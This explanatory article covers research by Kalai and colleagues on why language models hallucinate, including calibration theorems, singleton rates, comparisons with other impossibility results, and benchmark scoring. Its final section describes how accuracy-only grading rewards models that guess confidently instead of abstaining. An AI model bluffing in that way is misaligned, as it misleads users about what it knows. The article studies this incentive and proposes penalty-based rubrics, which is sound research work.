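# Why Language Models Hallucinate: The Statistical and Incentive Explanation of Kalai and Colleagues

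## Background and the 2023 theorem on facts seen only once

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. The computer scientists Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala, with two co-authors, explain hallucinations in two steps. First, training a model to predict text is enough to make it produce false statements about facts that appear too rarely in its training data. Second, developers tune and compare models with tests that count only correct answers. Both "I don't know" and a wrong answer score zero on these tests, so a model that guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and the false statements persist.

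*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example about Kalai's birthday. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

That paper is the second of three. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved a theorem about the first step. They posted the paper in November 2023 and published it the next year at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI joined them for the September 2025 paper, which broadened the theorem and added the argument about tests. In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised, peer-reviewed version in Nature,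 *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an added experiment on four frontier models.

Kalai did the 2023 work at Microsoft Research and joined OpenAI that year, according to Kalai's website. Kalai has since left OpenAI to co-found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Vempala was at Georgia Tech in 2023 and still holds a chair in computing there.

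### Pretraining, post-training and calibration

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant, for instance through reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. Developers usually also want post-training to reduce falsehoods. Nothing in the pretraining corpus marks a sentence as true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, points out.

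A model that predicts text can also generate it from the same probabilities, but a model that predicts well can still generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor gives them a fair amount of probability, which is useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same predictor generates a new sentence of this kind, with a different name, dish and day, that sentence will almost certainly be false.

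A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies that occur. The statistician A. P. Dawid introduced the notion in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day meets it without helping anyone predict which days will be wet.

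Kalai and Vempala extend the idea to generated statements. A model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the statements it generates with probability *z* have an average frequency of *z* in natural text. They use statements rather than words because one fact can be worded in many ways. To measure miscalibration, they group statements that have similar probabilities under the model and replace each statement's true frequency with its group's average. Miscalibration, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest gap between the model's probability for any set of statements and the set's probability under these averaged frequencies.

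A base model should be calibrated if training has minimized its loss. If the model gave some group of statements too much probability across the board, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, so the loss would not yet be at its minimum. Kalai and colleagues made this argument precise in 2025. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam are consistent with it, since the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model much less so. However, choosing among four letters is very different from writing freely, and Kalai and Vempala concede that computing the statement-level measure used in the theorem is infeasible for many models.

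### Arbitrary facts and the Good-Turing estimate

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in other data. A stranger's birthday is an example. By contrast, it is a systematic fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523, and a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can get this right without having seen that pair. OpenAI offers an analogy from image recognition. Given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm learns to tell the animals apart. If each photo is labeled with the pet's birthday instead, no algorithm, however advanced, will do well on new photos. A single topic can include both kinds of fact. What someone had for lunch is usually arbitrary, but Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same thing in the same place every day, because their lunches are predictable.

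For arbitrary facts, then, much depends on how many are missing from the training data. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next item sampled will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass. His estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of items in the sample that occur exactly once.

Suppose ten posts state the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F. Three of the ten (D, E and F) occur once, so the estimate is 3/10, and an eleventh post has roughly a 30% chance of stating a fact that none of the first ten contains. We can see why by removing one post at a time and checking whether the other nine state its fact. They do unless the removed post states D, E or F, so in three of the ten cases the removed post states a fact that the others don't.

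Ten posts are far too few for a reliable estimate. With probability 99%, the estimate lies within about 7.3/√*n* of the missing mass, where *n* is the sample size. That margin is about 0.007 for a million posts, but for ten it is larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Kalai and Vempala define the monofact rate as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The later papers use a similar measure, the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in data from the web, because developers remove duplicates from training corpora, pages such as minutes of public meetings contain many unremarkable facts found nowhere else, and in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items stays unique as the dataset grows.

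### The bound

In its simplest form the theorem reads as follows. With probability at least 99% over training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model, writing freely, produces a false statement of the kind in question, and *n* is the number of training documents. The third term is 300 times the ratio of true statements of that kind to plausible false ones. The factor is 3/δ for a failure probability δ, so a 99% guarantee makes it 300. The last term allows for sampling error in the Good-Turing estimate. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound on trained models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and call the last two terms negligible at realistic data sizes.

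Whether the third term is negligible depends on the kind of fact. Each row below is for a hypothetical corpus of one million documents about one kind of fact, and a model with a miscalibration of 0.05. The monofact rates for lunches and birthdays are the authors' hypothetical figures. The other inputs are made up for illustration, except the 364 wrong dates for each right birthday.

| Kind of fact | Monofact rate | False statements per true one | 300 × ratio | 7/√*n* | Hallucination rate is at least |
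|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about lunches | 0.50 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| References to publications | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0 (bound is empty) |
| Birthdays | 0.20 | 364 | 0.82 | 0.007 | 0 (bound is empty) |

In the birthday row, the 2023 bound is too weak to be useful because a date has too few wrong alternatives, though birthdays later became the authors' favourite example. The 2025 theorem, which treats generation errors as classification errors, replaces the older bound's 300/364 with 2/364. Their best-known illustration depends on that change: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

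### Assumptions and proof

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, that they contain no errors, that each states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these idealisations strengthen the result, because if a model hallucinates even after training on perfect data, bad data cannot be the whole cause. The limit of one fact per document may weaken it, since Kalai and Vempala grant that models might hallucinate less when documents hold several facts.

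The theorem makes two more assumptions. The first is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same chance of being true and the same expected frequency. A looser version of the second assumption lets the most likely unseen statement be up to *r* times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the third term of the bound by *r*.

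To illustrate the proof, suppose the monofact rate is 30%, so about 30% of what people write on the topic states facts absent from the training data. Suppose also that there are 1,000 such facts among a million unseen statements that all look plausible.

A calibrated model has to give these million statements a combined probability of about 30%. Grouping unseen statements with seen ones at equal probability would shift almost none of that 30% onto facts from the training data, because the unseen statements far outnumber the seen ones.

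A calibrated model therefore gives 30% of its output to the million unseen statements. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the 1,000 true ones from the rest, so on average they get a thousandth of that 30%, or 0.03% of everything the model writes. The remaining 29.97% is hallucination. A miscalibrated model can give the unseen statements less than 30%, which is why the bound subtracts miscalibration.

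The bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises the training facts. It outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the monofact rate, and a random training fact otherwise. It would be a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the same framework to examine whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They studied a simpler property they call innovation, which means that the model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. If truths are rare and unseen statements are equally likely to be true, innovation alone implies some hallucination with high probability, and more training data does not remove it. An uncalibrated model is therefore safe only if it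 never produces a new statement. Calibration makes the result quantitative, because a calibrated model must innovate at about the rate of the missing mass.

The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely suits facts about lunches and birthdays but fits science poorly. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that it gives a model essentially no probability of producing a true statement absent from its training data, and so rules out discovery. In chemistry or genomics, known results make some untested candidates far more plausible than others. The paper's revised theory allows for such candidates, and in that case facts seen once raise both the capacity for discovery and the risk of hallucination. This limits how broadly the 2023 theorem applies, but the theorem still holds for truly arbitrary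 facts.

### References, arithmetic and the word "must"

When the first paper appeared, the most notorious hallucinations were invented references. Lawyers had been fined $5,000 for filing legal research that cited non-existent cases. The theorem does not explain these hallucinations. Authors and institutions publicize their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to be listed on a CV, an institutional web page and several indexes. If so, few references appear only once, and the bound is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala infer this from how publishing works and offer no count. They suspect other causes, such as limited model capacity, and note that letting a model consult a database of facts could help even if the database came entirely from its own training data. The theorem also does not cover arithmetic errors, since arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn.

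"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" states that its result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The theorem applies to calibrated models, and a model can be uncalibrated. The paper gives the deliberately absurd example of a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. This model hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its predictions are worse by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small compared with the information in a long text. So predicting text fairly well does not strictly require hallucination.

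In 2025 Kalai and colleagues gave a more useful example, a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and answers everything else with "I don't know". They concluded that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI lists the belief that hallucinations are inevitable among the misconceptions the research should correct, because a model can abstain.

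Vempala later said in Georgia Tech's November 2026 article *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset." The claim that hallucinations are inevitable would contradict the papers if it left out the condition that the model is calibrated. Base models tend to be calibrated, but post-training can make them less so, as it did with GPT-4.

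## Theory: generation errors as classification errors

The 2023 theorem covers a model that writes without a prompt and never answers "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues removed both limits by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. They turned a language model into a classifier and proved that if the classifier often misjudges texts, the model must often write false ones, unless it is miscalibrated. The causes of misclassification that learning theorists have identified over decades therefore carry over to hallucination.

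### The Is-It-Valid problem

The theory divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. For hallucinations, *E* contains every text with at least one plausible falsehood. The Is-It-Valid problem is to classify a text as valid or as an error. Half of the examples come from the same distribution as the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked uniformly at random from *E*.

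The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the classifier labels the text valid. Otherwise it labels the text an error. Let err_iiv be the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong, and err the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Theorem 1 of the Nature paper then holds for any model:

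err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does. With prompts, the ratio uses the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

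The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it labels valid. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the examples, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So the model's error rate above the threshold is at least twice the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Suppose 30% of training text falls there. Training text supplies half of the classifier's examples, so these mistakes make up 15% of all examples, or 30% when doubled. At least 30% − δ of the model's output must fall below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be valid text from this region, because there are at most |V| such texts and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remaining output below the threshold, at least 30% − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.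 Adding the bounds for text above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to training text. If 60% of training text lies above the threshold but the model puts 70% of its output there, δ is 0.1. One could multiply all the above-threshold probabilities by a common factor slightly below 1, then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo derive how the loss changes with this factor. In this example, the derivative at a factor of 1 is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is δ, so lowering the factor slightly reduces the loss. The derivative must be zero when the loss is at its minimum, so δ must be zero there too.

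The argument requires a model flexible enough to make this adjustment, which seems a mild assumption for a large neural network. A low δ is also a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. In the setting without prompts, δ cannot exceed the 2023 measure of miscalibration, because it depends on only one set of texts. δ is also much easier to estimate, because an auditor can sample training text and model output and count how many of each lie above the threshold.

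### One birthday question, three models

Consider a question about one person's birthday, and suppose the training text always answers it with the date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The threshold is 1/364, and |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | True err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly among 365 dates | 1/2 | 0 | 0.995 | 364/365 ≈ 0.997 |
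| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1/2 | 1 | −0.005 | 0 |

The guesser gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold. Its classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the examples. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the bound almost equals the true error rate.

The model that has learned the date makes no mistakes in either task, and the bound is negative, so it tells us nothing.

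The third model is as bad a classifier as the guesser, because it also gives the right date a probability below the threshold. But it never writes anything false, which it achieves by being as miscalibrated as possible. All of its output is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so δ is 1 and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

A model that only recites its training examples avoids errors in a similar way. If errors outnumber training examples, the model gives everything it writes a probability above the threshold and any text it has never seen a probability below it. Its δ then equals the missing mass.

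### The singleton-rate theorem

Theorem 1 gives a number only once err_iiv is known. Kalai and colleagues worked out err_iiv for arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all other questions. The training text gives that answer with a probability fixed for each question, and otherwise abstains.

Now take a question whose answer is nowhere in the training data. The model's output cannot depend on the answer, so we can imagine that someone draws the answer only after training has ended. However the classifier has labelled the candidate answers, it will then be wrong half the time on average. The combined weight of such questions is the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Doubling the classifier's error gives the result, which is Theorem 3 in Nature and Theorem 2 in the 2025 preprint. With a probability of at least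 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, meaning the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, and min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the full formula gives a weaker lower bound than the paper's rule of thumb of at least 20% errors. The second term subtracts half a percentage point. With a million examples, the sampling term subtracts another 11.8 points, which leaves a bound of about 7.7% before we subtract δ. With 100 million examples the bound is 18%, and with fewer than roughly 330,000 the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. N counts examples about birthdays here, so the theorem strictly supports the rule of thumb only with a very large number of birthday statements.

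As in 2023, the lower bound on the error rate cannot be much higher, because a memorising algorithm comes close to it. The new version of the algorithm is perfectly calibrated. When it has not seen the answer to a question, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most 20.1% in the 100-million case.

This algorithm also shows why adding abstentions to the corpus does not solve the problem. Suppose people who write about a particular person's birthday give the date 60% of the time and otherwise say they don't know it. A calibrated model whose training data lacks the date copies those proportions, abstaining 40% of the time and inventing a date 60% of the time. The abstentions in the corpus reflect what the writers didn't know, which has little to do with what is missing from the model's training data. Abstentions do lower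 the floor, because they count towards N and never count as singletons, but they remove it only if almost no facts appear exactly once.

### Errors with other causes

A model can make errors even when the training data contains all the necessary information, because it may be the wrong kind of model for the task. Kalai and colleagues measure this limitation with opt, the lowest error rate that any classifier built from a given family of models can reach. If each question has C options, exactly one of them right, and the model cannot abstain, then its generation error rate satisfies err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt. This version of the bound does not require any assumption about calibration.

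Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". As a result, opt is 1/2 and the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

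Letter counting may be a modern case of errors that come from a poor model rather than missing information. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing information can't explain the difference.

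Kalai and colleagues also suggest that poor models could cause invented references. This is plausible, but they don't measure it, so the theory still lacks a tested explanation for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

The 2025 preprint lists three further causes of error. The first is computational hardness. If a cipher is secure, no efficient classifier can match encrypted messages to the originals better than chance. If there are a million possible messages and the training text always gives the right decryption, a calibrated model that cannot break the cipher will still decrypt messages wrongly at least 99.9998% of the time. The second is distribution shift, where users ask questions unlike the training text. For example, a model may wrongly say that a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers, because such trick questions are rare in the training text. The third is falsehoods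 in the training data, which base models repeat. The preprint notes that post-training reduces some of these, such as conspiracy theories. It gives no theorem for the second and third causes.

### How much the theorem explains

Theorem 1 is correct for any model, but its lower bound on the error rate is large only where classification is hard. Haupt (2025), in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, slides for a Stanford reading group, accepts that δ and |V|/|E| are small but doubts whether the case for hardness is as convincing. Kalai and colleagues prove hardness for random facts, secure ciphers and trigram models. Outside these cases the doubt is fair, because nobody has measured err_iiv for most of what people ask. The classifier in the theorem is also built from the model itself, so a high err_iiv may mean only that this model is bad at a task that a better one could do.

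The random facts are an idealisation too. A stranger's birthday is close to a uniform draw, but a stranger's name gives clues to their nationality. A model that guesses nationalities will often be right, and the singleton-rate theorem does not cover such partly predictable facts. The theorem also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the proportions differ. That seems right for unfamiliar questions, but people who ask mostly about famous people would see fewer errors.

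Other simplifications affect what counts as an error. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. The theory also does not account for context outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. However, the 2025 version improves on the 2023 framework by allowing a true statement to be valid even if the source of the training text would never contain it. In the 2023 framework, as Das and Srivastava point out, a fact is whatever that source might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something Wikipedia would not contain.

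The main restriction is that the lower bound on errors applies only to calibrated models, and assistants need not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues state that assistants *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense, since they should not hallucinate. So the theorem cannot explain why false statements survive post-training, which the paper attributes to tests that reward guessing.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

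Other researchers have proved results that sound stronger. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computer program that maps each question to an answer, and they assume that each question has one correct answer. Using Georg Cantor's diagonalization technique, they list all the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

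This holds for any architecture and any amount of training data, but Xu and colleagues construct the "truth" in their proof so that the models will get it wrong. The proof gives no reason to expect errors about birthdays and doesn't show how often errors occur. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge.

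Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal proof but deny that it matters in practice, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time and so on, then all the questions after the twentieth together come up about once in a million. They prove that, with enough error-free data, a program can make its probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their program memorises every answer in the training data and returns an empty response to everything else. The amount of data it needs, which they concede can be huge, grows exponentially with the length of the questions.

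This reply is compatible with the result of Kalai and colleagues. The memorising program fails only on questions it has never seen, so its failure rate is the missing mass. Both the missing mass and the singleton rate go to zero with unlimited data, but they can be substantial with any actual corpus. When the program fails, it outputs a blank, which Kalai and colleagues would count as an abstention. Suzuki and colleagues also misread the 2023 theorem, which they set aside because they think it concerns training data that differs from the real world. In that theorem, the training data come from the same distribution that is being measured.

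Das and Srivastava found that more data alone does not remove hallucination. Their result covers a case left open by a second bound from 2023, which needs fewer assumptions but gives no useful limit once the corpus is large enough. It does not contradict the example of the memorising program, because it applies only to models that still produce statements from outside their training data, and the memorising program never does.

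A third group of results concerns models that see more and more examples of an unknown language, meaning any set of valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that if the language comes from a list of candidates, even an infinite one, some algorithm will produce only new, valid strings after finitely many examples. So generating new text does not by itself force errors. However, the result does not cover arbitrary facts such as birthdays. With infinitely many people, the possible assignments of birthdays are too numerous to list, and knowing any number of birthdays does not help predict the next one.

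The algorithm also gives up part of the language to become valid. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most collections of candidate languages, a model cannot avoid errors and still eventually cover every valid string. Their proof applies to a large class of models that includes next-word predictors. The result resembles the calibration argument, in which a model must also give unseen truths their share of its output. Kalavasis and colleagues, however, find a way to avoid errors while keeping the full range. A model can do both in the limit, for every listable collection, if it also sees examples marked as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training may play this role.

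Whether hallucination is inevitable therefore depends on what we require of a model. Kalai and colleagues are right that a calibrated base model must hallucinate when many arbitrary facts appear only once in its training data, and theirs is the only one of these impossibility results that ties the rate to something countable in a corpus. Xu and colleagues are right that no program can answer every possible question correctly. Neither result shows that a deployed assistant must state falsehoods, because an assistant can decline to answer. The 2025 preprint cites Xu and colleagues among those who call hallucination inevitable and offers its database with a calculator as a counterexample. That system hallucinates under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, because "I don't know" is not the correct answer to the question, though it does not in ordinary usage or in the sense used in their paper's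 discussion section.

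## Scoring: why accuracy rewards guessing, and the proposed repair

Post-training could teach an assistant to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy tests give developers little reason to train it that way. They support this with a short proof about grading and a survey of ten benchmarks.

### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

A binary grader scores each response 1 or 0, giving 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The test-taker knows this rule and the plausible responses, but not which responses earn a point. Observation 1 of the paper is that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

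The proof that some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining starts with the probability the test-taker assigns to each response earning the point. At least one response must earn it, so these probabilities add up to 1 or more. Abstentions never earn the point and the list of responses is finite, so at least one real answer has a probability above zero. That answer's expected score equals its probability, so it is higher than the zero for abstaining. On a birthday question with 365 possible dates, the best guess has at least a 1 in 365 chance.

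Kalai and colleagues call this proof trivial. It does not depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models that search the web. When the search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The proof does require that the question has an answer other than "I don't know", and some tests include questions that don't. For example, one bias benchmark describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the answer marked correct is that nobody can tell.

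Two hypothetical models take a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. Both can answer 600 questions correctly and can only guess on the other 400. The first model leaves those 400 blank and scores 60%. The second picks at random, gets about 100 right and 300 wrong, and scores about 70%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts the second model first, although it has no more knowledge and makes about 300 more errors. Two OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the model with far more errors had slightly higher accuracy.

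Observation 1 shows that binary grading favors guessing, but not by how much. If the 400 unknown questions were about strangers' birthdays, the guesser would get about one of them right. It would score 60.1%, compared with 60% for the model that abstains, and would make 399 false statements. Binary grading therefore rewards guessing only slightly on the arbitrary facts central to the theory of base models. The reward is much larger when a model can narrow the answer down to a few candidates.

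### Ten benchmarks, nine of them binary

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for open-source models, each combine several existing benchmarks. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own benchmark. Together the four leaderboards use ten different benchmarks, three of which appear in both HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard.

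| Benchmark | Content | Leaderboard | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed instructions | HELM, Open LLM | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | Match with the right answer | None |
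| WildBench | Real user chats | HELM | Score from 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | Match with the right answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Its own | Patch passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Its own | Multiple choice or match | None |

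Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give a score of 3 or 4 to responses that don't help the user solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 to fair responses that contain factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the benchmarks also use language models as judges, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further encourages bluffing.

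Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain that this can't replace a measure of hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has a perfect calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all right.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten leaderboards, chosen for their influence, so "nine out of ten" is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Influence is the right criterion for their argument. Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and Stanford's 2025 AI Index used six of the ten.

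Hugging Face stopped updating the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues kept their June 2025 readings of the other three and reported no change in scoring. The clearest changes have come from elsewhere. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test of 6,000 factual questions that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper describing the test, cites Kalai and colleagues on how current evaluations reward guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the test's net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many right answers as wrong ones.

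The company also includes the test in its general index for ranking models, as Kalai and colleagues recommend for such measures. In version 5.0 of the index, accuracy on the test still counts for more than the non-hallucination rate, with a weight of 10% compared with 5%, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. Kalai and colleagues also point to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one.

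### Why another hallucination test may not be enough

Researchers had published plenty of hallucination tests before 2025, but few reached the main leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding another would achieve much, because abstaining when unsure lowers a model's score on every binary benchmark. They contrast this with starting too many responses with "Certainly", which a developer can fix with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

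One test's effect on a leaderboard's ranking depends on its penalty and its weight. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests like the one the two invented models took. Nine are binary, and the tenth deducts three points for each wrong answer. On the tenth, the abstainer averages 0.6 points per question and the guesser −0.2, but the guesser still leads across all ten, 0.61 to 0.60. If the tenth test deducted nine points instead, the guesser would trail, 0.43 to 0.60. A single test with a large penalty could therefore outweigh nine binary ones, but only if the leaderboard included it in the average.

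### Error penalties and the correctness threshold

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the benchmarks that developers already report. Wrong answers should cost points, and each question should state how many.

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model that has probability *p* of being right expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points if it answers. This is more than zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, that is, when

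*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*

The correctness threshold *t* is the point above which answering beats abstaining. Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the four penalties used in the Nature paper, and its last two columns give the invented models' total scores on their 1,000 questions.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score of a 60%-confident answer | Better response | Guesser | Abstainer |
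|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer | 700 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain | −200 | 600 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain | −2,000 | 600 |

At *L* = 1, a model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At *L* = 3, it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The 2025 preprint has the right formula but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. The correct penalty is 3, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds.

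### Why the question should state the penalty

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for its models, ranks a correct answer above abstaining, and abstaining above a wrong answer, but doesn't assign numerical scores.

If a benchmark hides its penalty for wrong answers, a higher penalty favors more cautious models, and developers could argue endlessly about how high it should be. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it guesses and could score highest at every penalty level. Kalai and colleagues think the exact penalty then matters much less, and that benchmark designers could even pick it at random.

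A model has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration if it answers when its probability of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The preprint mistakenly reverses this condition.) The model never has to state a probability. Evaluators can check for behavioural calibration by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

Behavioural calibration is very different from the calibration of a base model. The model that guesses uniformly among 365 dates is calibrated in the base-model sense, but a behaviourally calibrated model with the same knowledge would decline to answer at any confidence threshold above 1/365. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since trained a small model for behavioural calibration.

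In 2025 Kalai and colleagues called the stated thresholds "confidence targets". Their sample instruction is to answer only if more than *t* confident, and it includes the penalty for a mistake. In the 2026 version they used the broader term "open rubrics". A question has an open rubric if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions are scored. Ordinary accuracy scoring also qualifies, as long as the question includes an instruction to make a best guess.

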